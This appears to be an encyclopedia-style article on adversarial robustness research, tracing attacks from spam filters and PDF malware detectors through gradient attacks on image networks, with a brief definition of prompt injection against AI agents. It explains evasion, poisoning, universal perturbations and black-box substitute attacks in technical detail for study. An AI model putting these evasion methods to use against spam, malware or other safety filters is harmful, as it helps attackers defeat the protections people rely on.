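# Adversarial robustness research from spam filters to AI agents

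## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand such inputs. Researchers first studied the problem in spam filters, starting in 2004. Interest grew quickly after 2013, when they found the same weakness in deep neural networks, the kind of model behind modern image recognition. Most of the field's vocabulary dates from the work on images.

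The standard example is a photograph of a tabby cat. In 2017 LabSix, a student group at MIT, altered it so that Google's Inception v3, an image-recognition network, classified it as guacamole. According to Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, the picture has 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or about 268,000 numbers, and none changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The two pictures look the same to a person. Athalye chose guacamole as the target arbitrarily. In the version shown in the security researcher Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the network is 88% confident of "tabby cat" before the change and 99% confident of "guacamole" after it.

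Carlini grants that this particular mistake threatens nobody, but researchers cared about it because the method is general. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons to study such attacks. The first is security, since someone who can turn a cat into guacamole may also be able to get a malicious file past a malware detector, and has a reason to try. The second is that attacks can test for rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, whereas an attacker goes looking for one. If a capable attacker cannot make the system fail, it probably won't fail by chance either. A successful attack, however, doesn't mean that the failure would ever happen by accident. For example, LabSix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects*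 (2017) shows the network recognising the guacamole cat as a cat again once the altered picture is slightly rotated. The third reason is scientific. Networks that match people on ordinary photographs can fall to the level of random guessing under changes that people don't notice, which suggests that the networks reach their answers in a quite different way.

### How an attack finds the change

A classifier is a function that takes an input, here the colour values of an image, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. The function depends on the model's parameters, often millions of numbers learned in training.

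Training a classifier requires a measure of how wrong it is on a given image, called the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.13 if that probability is 88% and 4.6 if it is 1%. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that one might adjust. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly.

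In training, a program computes the gradient with respect to the parameters and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, over and over, on many images. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and moves the colour values in the direction that raises the loss. Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, notes from an MIT lecture, set the two problems side by side. With θ for the parameters, x for the image, y for its correct label and d for the perturbation, meaning the change to the image:

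Training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y)

Attack: choose d to maximise loss(θ, x + d, y), keeping d small

An attacker needs almost no tools that the developer didn't already have. As Carlini puts it, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." He contrasts this with ordinary software, where people have to find bugs one by one because a compiled program has no gradient to guide them.

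The guacamole attack is a targeted variant, which means it has to produce one particular label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The attacker therefore lowers the loss that the model would have if the target label were correct. Athalye printed this loss as the attack ran. After 10 steps it was 4.19, a probability of about 1.5% for guacamole. After 20 steps it was 0.58, or 56%, and after 100 steps it was below 0.01, or over 99%.

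Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation seldom has any effect, as Belyaeva and colleagues point out, though the two may look alike. The attack works because the gradient gives a direction for each change, so that all the changes push the loss the same way.

### The formal definition and the perturbation budget

The standard definition has two conditions. Given an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a perturbation d such that

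predicted class of (x + d) ≠ y, and ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of d, and the limit ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. Without the second condition the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of real guacamole, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Researchers therefore choose ε small enough that the correct label should stay the same for every image within the budget, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard. Limiting the size of the change is a proxy for keeping the right answer the same, and it suits some subjects better than others. In malware detection, Carlini and colleagues note, the altered program may look very different from the original as long as it still does its damage.

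Most work on images uses one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, a grey image might have three pixels, with brightness values of 100, 150 and 200. If one attacker changes them by +4, −4 and +4, the perturbation has an L-infinity norm of 4 and an L2 norm of the square root of 48, about 6.9. If another attacker lowers the middle pixel by 5 and leaves the others alone, both norms are 5. An L-infinity budget of 4 would allow only the first attack, and an L2 budget of 5 would allow only the second. Roughly, an L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while an L2 budget makes the attacker choose between many tiny changes and a few big ones.

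Robustness research often uses two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as cats, dogs, airplanes and trucks. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000 classes and larger photographs, which many networks take in at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Experiments on CIFAR-10 need relatively little computing power, and much of what the field knows about defences comes from them.

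The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Computers store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that it runs from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change all 3,072 values in an image by up to 8 steps each, about 3% of the full range. A value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5 on the same 0-to-1 scale, which allows a change of little more than 2 steps per value if the attacker changes all of them equally, or 127 steps if the attacker changes only one. For ImageNet the usual L-infinity limit is 4/255, twice the change used in the guacamole cat example.

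Researchers don't expect real attackers to respect these limits. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited", but argue that a model that fails even here will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. That seems right, but it means a low score is much more informative than a high one.

### Threat models and access

A budget is one part of a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In the guacamole cat example, the attacker wants the label "guacamole", has a full copy of the network, and may change each colour value by at most 2/255. Defences need a threat model too. If a developer calls a model "robust" without specifying which attacks count, no experiment can clearly disprove the claim. If every attack counts, the claim is false, because a drastic enough change will fool any model.

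Attackers differ most in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the parameters and can at most send inputs and see the outputs, which may include probabilities or only the top label. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls the cases in between gray-box, such as when an attacker knows a network's design but not its parameters. Black-box attacks are harder than white-box ones, but NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. An attacker can also build an adversarial example on a different model and try it on the target, and such attacks often transfer.

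Researchers assume white-box access, even though companies rarely give attackers their models' parameters, because a defence that depends on nobody finding out how it works tends not to last. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret for the same reason. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a budget also withstands every black-box attack within it, but a model that withstands every black-box attack may still be vulnerable to a white-box one.

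### Robust accuracy and why it is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, so one successful perturbation makes the image count as an error. The two can differ widely. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

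The definition covers every perturbation, but there are too many to try. Each colour value can move up to 8 steps up or down or stay the same, which gives 17 settings. A small picture has 3,072 such values, so the number of possible variants has 3,780 digits. No known shortcut works in general. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no one knows an algorithm that stays fast as the network grows.

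Researchers run the best attacks they have and count the images the classifier still gets right. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right and an attack then fools it on 30 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 60%. If somebody later finds an attack that fools it on 10 more, the figure drops to 50%, although the classifier hasn't changed. The measured value is therefore an upper bound on the true one, because a successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack may only mean that the attack was poor. A certified defence provides a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer on a given image. This gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, often far below the true value.

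Measured robustness can be far higher than true robustness. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used attacks that do not rely on the model's own gradients to reduce the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to near zero. Carlini describes a later defence, published at a leading security conference, that had 92% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Under the attack its creators supplied, accuracy rose to 100% on the images tested. The attack was supposed to raise the loss, which should have lowered accuracy, so Carlini changed one character in the code to make it lower the loss instead. Accuracy then fell to 5%.

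Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard to make accidental overestimates of robustness rarer. They test each model with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each run only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. One of the four uses no gradients, so it can test models whose gradients are misleading. If anyone finds an attack that works better against a particular model, the leaderboard also records the lower score. Using the same procedure for every model makes the scores comparable, but they are still upper bounds on robustness.

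*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at a budget of 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Even this model classifies about 18 of every 100 test images correctly before AutoAttack alters them and incorrectly afterwards. The best undefended classifier has 99.5% clean accuracy.

### Language models, chatbots and agents

Since 2022 much of the research has moved from image classifiers to language models. A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write text. A chatbot is a language model that converses with a user, and its developer has usually trained it to refuse some requests. An agent is a language model that takes several steps using tools such as email, a web browser or a code shell, with the result of each step feeding into the next. Agents read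 a lot of material that their users did not write, which exposes them to prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in that material.

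## Spam filters and malware detectors, 2004 to 2013

Spammers were building adversarial examples before researchers began to study them. Paul Graham, a programmer who had helped to popularise spam filters that learn from examples in 2002, reported in *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) that spam designed to get past such filters was starting to appear. He saw only two ways to do this, adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. Spammers were trying both, so far without much luck, and his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. In a talk the same year, John Graham-Cumming, the developer of a free filter called POPFile, listed eleven tricks he had found while reading spam, including a message that consisted only of a picture (Graham-Cumming, 2003).

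### How a filter weighs words

Most of these filters used a method called naive Bayes. The filter counts how often each word occurs in known spam and in known legitimate mail, and gives the word a weight, the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates. The weight is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter then adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. Such a classifier is linear, meaning each word adds the same amount to the sum whatever else the message contains.

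For example, a very small filter might have a threshold of 1.5 and know five words:

pills +3.0, cheap +2.0, thanks −1.0, meeting −1.5, attached −2.2

With natural logarithms, a weight of +3.0 means that "pills" is about 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and −2.2 means that "attached" is about 9 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The message "cheap pills" scores 5.0, so the filter blocks it. The spammer wants to keep both words because they sell the product, so he has to add other words that lower the score by at least 3.5. He starts with the most negative weights. No single word is enough, because even "attached" leaves the score at 2.8. Adding "meeting" as well lowers it to 1.3, so the message gets through, and a person reading it still sees an offer of cheap pills. No other pair works ("attached" and "thanks" leave 1.8).

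In 2002 Graham argued that real spammers could not know a filter's weights, because the words that best mark mail as legitimate are the names of friends and the terms of the recipient's work, which differ for everyone. Graham-Cumming tested that argument on POPFile and presented the results at a spam conference at MIT in January 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that adding random words hardly worked: only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then gave the attacker feedback by including a remote image in each message that revealed whether it had been delivered, and used the results to train a second Bayesian filter on the added words. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past the first filter.

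He considered the attack impractical, and it fails against mail programs that don't load remote images. In a mailing-list post a few weeks later, *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) described a way to guess the words without sending test messages, by collecting the uncommon words that appeared near his email address online. About 40% of them were "pure ham" ("ham" means legitimate mail). This worked less well than feedback, but it weakened Graham's claim that spammers had no way to find out which words to use.

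### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was the first systematic treatment of the problem, which it modeled as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones, with a much larger loss for blocking a legitimate message than for letting spam in. The adversary gains a fixed amount for each spam message delivered and takes a penalty for every change to it. The adversary's best move is to make the changes that get the message past the filter with the smallest total penalty, as long as the gain from delivery is larger. If every added word carries the same penalty, the adversary can add the best words first, as in the example above. If the penalties differ, finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, but Dalvi and colleagues give a fast method that can approximate it as closely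 as desired.

The classifier can then anticipate this move. When it receives a message x′, it considers every spam message x that the adversary would have turned into exactly x′, and adds up their probabilities. With A(x) for the adversary's best disguise of x:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over all x for which A(x) = x′

In practice, a message becomes suspect if the filter would have blocked it but for one very innocent word.

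Dalvi and colleagues compared an ordinary naive Bayes filter with one designed to anticipate an adversary's changes, using 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The adversary gained 20 units for each spam message delivered and lost one for each word added, so it could add about 20 words per message. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The filter designed for the attack missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the adversary could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the filter designed for the attack missed 164.

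The recovery from 481 to 93 depends on the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs, that the adversary knows the filter's weights, and that the adversary doesn't suspect the filter has changed. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds of adding words, it never settled. The words the adversary added became signs of spam, so the adversary dropped them, and then they became signs of legitimate mail again.

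### Evading a filter by asking it questions

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter. Its attacker has one message that the filter blocks, one that it delivers, and a test account behind the filter. The attacker tries to get the spam through by changing as few words as possible.

The attacker starts from the delivered message and treats it as a heavily changed version of the spam message. The attacker undoes every change that isn't needed to get past the filter, then looks for any two changes that a single different one can replace, and repeats both steps until neither helps. Lowd and Meek proved that the result has at most twice as many changes as the best possible solution. If a solution with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would do more than the two least useful changes in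 the attacker's message combined, so the attacker could still have replaced those two with it. The number of test messages grows only polynomially with the number of words, because the attacker doesn't have to work out which words can affect the filter's decision, a problem that is NP-complete.

More than half of the successful attack runs on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages made at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and none made over 50% more. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the median run against naive Bayes changed 23 words and used 261,000 test messages. With only the 1,000 most common words, it changed 34 words and used 25,000 test messages. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs in which the attack could not start because swapping words in the body of the email did not change the filter's decision.

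In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek counted how many good words a spammer would have to add to get half of all currently blocked spam through. They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which also uses word weights and a threshold but chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

| How the attacker finds the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
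|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public text | 112 words, no test messages | 149 words, no test messages |
| Takes the first good words found by testing | 59 words, 3,083 test messages | 20 words, 4,262 test messages |
| Searches for the best words by testing | 29 words, 61,982 test messages | 9 words, 68,987 test messages |

The best guesses were words common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam. Adding random dictionary words made a message more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained them. To test words, the attacker builds a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds one word at a time. In the small filter above, "cheap pills attached thanks" scores 1.8, just enough to be blocked, so any word that gets it delivered must have a negative weight.

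Accuracy on ordinary inputs was already a poor guide to the robustness of spam filters. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it was much easier to evade for an attacker who could test words, because it relied on a few words with very large weights. When Lowd and Meek trained it to use smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, though it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

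Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. By adding up to 100 words per message, the strongest attack got 87% of previously blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter and over 99.9% past the maximum entropy filter. After retraining on such messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The attacker did not look for new words after the retraining, so the test measured recovery from an old attack. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new word lists.

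### Evasion and poisoning

Retraining a filter on incoming mail carries its own risk, because attackers send some of that mail. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks by their influence, their specificity and the kind of harm they do. Influence is whether the attack changes the training data. A causative attack does, while an exploratory attack looks for mistakes in the finished model. Researchers now usually call these poisoning and evasion, and adversarial examples are a form of evasion. Specificity ranges from attacks on one particular item, such as a single intrusion that has to get through, to attacks for which any error will do. (Attacks on one item are called "targeted", but in a different sense from the guacamole cat attack, which aimed for a particular wrong label.) As for harm, an integrity attack gets something harmful accepted,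 while an availability attack causes so many errors that people stop using the system.

Researchers also tested poisoning attacks on spam filters. Graham-Cumming's 2006 review describes an experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam that a filter learned from. The filter began to treat those words as suspicious and blocked more legitimate mail. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming also tried to dilute what a filter had learned about spam by sending it messages that each contained one meaningless word. He had to send 341,700 of them to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, which would not be worthwhile for any spammer.

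Barreno and colleagues worked out the cost of poisoning for a simple detector of unusual network traffic. The detector represents each event as a point, draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data, and raises an alarm for anything outside. It regularly retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker can place points just inside the edge, so that the average, and the sphere with it, drifts towards the intrusion that the attacker wants accepted. If the detector starts with N ordinary points and the attacker has to move the sphere by D times its radius, the number of attack points M satisfies

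M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 ordinary points, moving the sphere by one radius takes at least 1,718 attack points, and moving it by three radii takes at least 19,086. The number of points needed grows exponentially with distance, which favours the defender. But the formula assumes that no new legitimate data arrives during the attack, and the attacker may need only a small shift.

### Gradient attacks on digits and PDF files

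Attacks on trained models had so far mainly targeted linear classifiers, where the same words help the attacker in every message. In a non-linear classifier, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the input, so no fixed list of good words exists. This gave some reason to hope that non-linear classifiers would resist attacks, and according to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF malware detectors, earlier work had reported that non-linear detectors did.

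*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) used a gradient instead of a list of words to choose changes to the input. Essentially the same method was later used for the guacamole cat. The classifier computes a score, positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones, and the attacker follows the gradient to lower the score while staying within a maximum distance of the original input. The attacker keeps lowering the score after it turns negative, because a slight adjustment of the threshold would stop an input that had only just crossed it. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same for every input, so the method reduces to adding the words that lower the score most, in order.

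They first tried the attack on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. They limited the total change in grey values to 5,000, an average of about 6 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack reliably made the classifier label a 3 as a 7, though the altered picture only weakly resembled a 7.

The more serious test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detectors counted keywords that describe a file's internal structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only raise the counts. With the detectors set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier. A non-linear version was harder to evade but failed in much the same way. To test an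 attacker without a copy of the detector, Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on 100 files the detector had labelled and attacked that instead. The resulting files evaded the original detector only slightly less often.

Small neural networks seemed much more robust because their score was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack's objective that rewarded similarity to known harmless files. This gave the attack a direction to follow where the score was flat, and the attack evaded the networks far more often.

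### Who was first

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the first work on adversarial examples to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004. Many accounts begin instead with the work of Szegedy and colleagues on deep image classifiers, which Biggio and Roli call the field's "primary misconception". They argue that deep learning researchers rediscovered much that was already known, and point out that the field had a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2007 and a yearly workshop on AI and security that reached its tenth edition in 2017. Biggio and Roli are not neutral, since both worked on the 2013 attack on PDF detectors, but the record supports them on most points. Before the work on deep networks drew attention, researchers had already published attacks framed as optimisation problems with a limit on the change, attacks that used gradients, and attacks that used a substitute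 model. Spammers had also already put misleading noise in images. In 2006 and 2007 they sent large numbers of messages as images, and when filters began to read the text in them, the spammers added noise that people could read through but the software couldn't.

Some of this research predates 2004. Biggio and Roli mention work by Matsumoto and colleagues, who fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like materials. Barreno and colleagues trace the theory of poisoning to Kearns and Li, who showed in 1993 that a learner can in general keep its error rate below ε only if an attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training data. For an error rate of 10%, the limit is about 9%.

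Work on deep networks showed that models that were becoming very accurate on photographs failed under changes too small for a person to see. Nothing in the spam or PDF work predicted this, and it had been reasonable to expect that a better model of the message would remove the obvious weakness of a filter that counts words. Biggio and colleagues' networks had a single hidden layer and about 100 keyword counts as input, and the changes to their altered digits were visible. The limit on the change, which for Dalvi and colleagues represented what a spammer would spend, came to represent what a person would fail to notice in an image. Critics later asked which real attacker needed to go unnoticed.

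## Adversarial examples in deep neural networks, 2013 to 2017

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Szegedy and colleagues found that, for every network they studied and every image they tried, they could alter the network's answer by making a tiny change to that image.

### The search for the smallest change

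Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r, measured by the L2 norm, that would make the network answer l:

minimise ‖r‖ such that predicted class of (x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Solving this exactly is too hard for a deep network, so they minimised a sum instead:

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The first term penalises large changes, and the second penalises any answer other than l. If c is too high, the best choice is to leave the picture unchanged, and if c is too low, the search changes the picture more than necessary. The researchers repeated the search with different values of c to find a small change that still produced the answer l.

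AlexNet, a leading network for ImageNet photographs, labelled a random selection of pictures as ostriches after they were altered to produce that label. The average change over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. On MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, perturbations averaging about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable but only reduced accuracy to 51%.

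Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples built for one network can also fool others, even those that began training with different random values and learned from different images. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second half, then built adversarial examples for one of the first two. These fooled the other network trained on the same half 26% of the time and the network trained on the other half 6% of the time. Noise of the same size caused error rates of 2% to 3%. When they enlarged the perturbations to an average size of 0.1, the adversarial examples fooled the two networks 98% and 43% of the time, while noise of that size still caused error rates below 3%. Across all pairs of networks with no training images in common, the enlarged perturbations transferred 22%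 to 50% of the time.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could magnify a change in its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000 for the whole network. A small enough product would have ruled out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't prove they exist, because the network may never magnify a real change by that much.

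Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every number but are almost never hit by a random draw. That would explain why networks did so well on ordinary test images, but it doesn't readily explain why two networks trained on different data would make errors on the same inputs.

### The linearity argument

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. They started with a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs as the early spam filters did. An attacker who may change every input by up to ε gets the largest effect by raising each input with a positive weight by ε and lowering each input with a negative weight by ε. Every input then pushes the score the same way, by ε times the size of its weight,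 so the total is

change in score = ε × mean absolute weight × number of inputs

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. If a linear classifier's weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, an attacker who changes each input by the usual limit of 8/255, about 3% of its range, can move the score by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, this can lower it from 0.5 to −0.46, which reduces the probability of the correct class from 62% to 39%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, they typically move the score by only about 0.017.

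The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though the largest change to any single input stays the same. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 inputs, so with the same mean weight the score would change by about 47. This assumes that the weights don't shrink as the number of inputs grows, but it shows why intuition from two or three dimensions is unreliable here.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Close to a given image, the gradient should therefore do the job of the weights. This led to the fast gradient sign method:

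x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1, so every input moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack needs only one gradient calculation, where the earlier search needed many. For a linear two-class model it is the best possible attack within the budget. One such model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, went from 1.6% errors to 99% at an ε of 0.25. The results for other models were similar:

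| Images and model | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear classifier with ten classes | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, deep network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, deep network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These budgets are larger than those that later became standard. An ε of 0.25 lets each pixel change by up to a quarter of its full range. That change is easy to see, but people still read the digits easily because almost every pixel is either ink or blank paper. The CIFAR-10 figure applies to rescaled pixel values, so it isn't directly comparable with 8/255. But on an ImageNet photograph, a change equivalent to the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to make GoogLeNet, another leading network, change its classification.

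The success of such a crude attack supported the argument. Goodfellow and colleagues also varied ε for a single digit and found that the network's scores for the ten classes changed almost linearly. The wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε, which would not be expected if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets. For comparison, they tested a network built from units that respond only near particular points. It still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. They could not get deeper networks of this sort to train well.

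*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted", but support for it has since weakened. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behaved less linearly in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, and in 2026 Salvatore and colleagues listed local linearity as one of several proposed explanations. The arithmetic for linear models is still correct, and the attack works whether or not the explanation is right.

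### Attacks in many small steps

The gradient is a reliable guide only close to the image at which the attacker computes it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, a paper mainly about printed pictures, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one:

next x′ = clip(x′ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x′))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" keeps each value within ε of the original. They used steps of 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, and took ten steps when ε was 8. With the single-step attack, a colour value of 120 becomes 112 or 128, unless its slope is exactly zero. With the repeated attack, it might rise for six steps and fall for four as the gradient changes, ending at 122. Researchers later used a version of this attack, called projected gradient descent, to train more robust networks.

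Kurakin and colleagues also introduced a variant for ImageNet, where many of the 1,000 classes are so alike that an attack might only cause the network to label one breed of sled dog as another. The variant moves the picture towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which produces errors such as labeling a dog as an airplane.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, compared the three attacks on Inception v3 with a budget of 16 out of 255. They then tried the successful examples on a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start.

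| Attack | Error rate on the attacked network | Share of successful examples that also fooled the second network |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 65% | 56% |
| Many steps away from the correct label | 78% | 46% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 100% | 13% |

The error rates include the pictures that the network got wrong before the attack, about 22% for this design. Error rates under the single-step attack stayed between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32. The more thorough attacks transferred less well, possibly because they exploited details of one network's parameters, though Kurakin and colleagues did not test this. The single-step attack could therefore be the better choice for an attacker without access to the target network.

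### One perturbation for most images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found a single faint pattern that changes the network's answer on most photographs, much as a spammer can add the same list of good words to many emails.

The algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of images one at a time. It skips any image on which the current pattern already changes the network's answer. For each of the others, it finds the smallest addition that would change the answer, adds it to the pattern, and trims the result to fit the size limit. It goes through the set several times until the pattern works on the desired share of images.

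With 10,000 training images and an L-infinity budget of 10 out of 255, the patterns changed the answers of six ImageNet networks on 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images. These figures include changes to answers that were already wrong. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. In a separate comparison with an L2 budget, a universal perturbation fooled one network on 85% of images, while a random perturbation of the same size fooled it on 10%.

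The pattern works because the directions that lead to a wrong answer are similar from one photograph to the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest change that would move each of many images out of its correct class, and found that the directions of most of these changes lay close to a small subspace of all possible changes. A random perturbation drawn from 100 dimensions of that subspace fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images. The patterns also transferred between networks. One built for the network VGG-19 fooled each of the other five on at least 53% of images. An attacker could therefore prepare a pattern in advance and add it to any picture without running a calculation on the picture or the target network.

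### Attacking a hidden model through a substitute

An attacker who does not know the target's parameters can attack a substitute model instead, as Biggio and colleagues did with a PDF detector in 2013. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) applied this approach to deep networks on remote servers. The attacker saw only the top label for each query and had no large collection of training data.

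The attacker starts with a small set of suitable images, such as ten examples of each digit, sends them to the target for labelling, and trains a substitute network on the labels. This first substitute is poor, so the attacker needs more labelled images. Papernot and colleagues made new images by shifting every pixel of each existing one by 0.1, using the substitute's gradient to find the direction to which its output was sensitive. Random noise did not work because the substitute learned nothing useful from the target's labels for it. The attacker sends the shifted images to the target for labelling, retrains the substitute on the larger set, and repeats. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker then runs the fast gradient sign method on the substitute and sends the resulting images to the target.

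The first target was a classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained networks on data that customers uploaded. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and received access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but no information about its design. A substitute that started from 150 other MNIST digits reached only 81.20% accuracy, yet the hosted classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with it. With a substitute that started from 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, accuracy was 67.00% and the attack still succeeded 78.72% of the time. An inaccurate substitute can therefore be enough for an attack, as long as the changes to an input that fool it also tend to fool the target.

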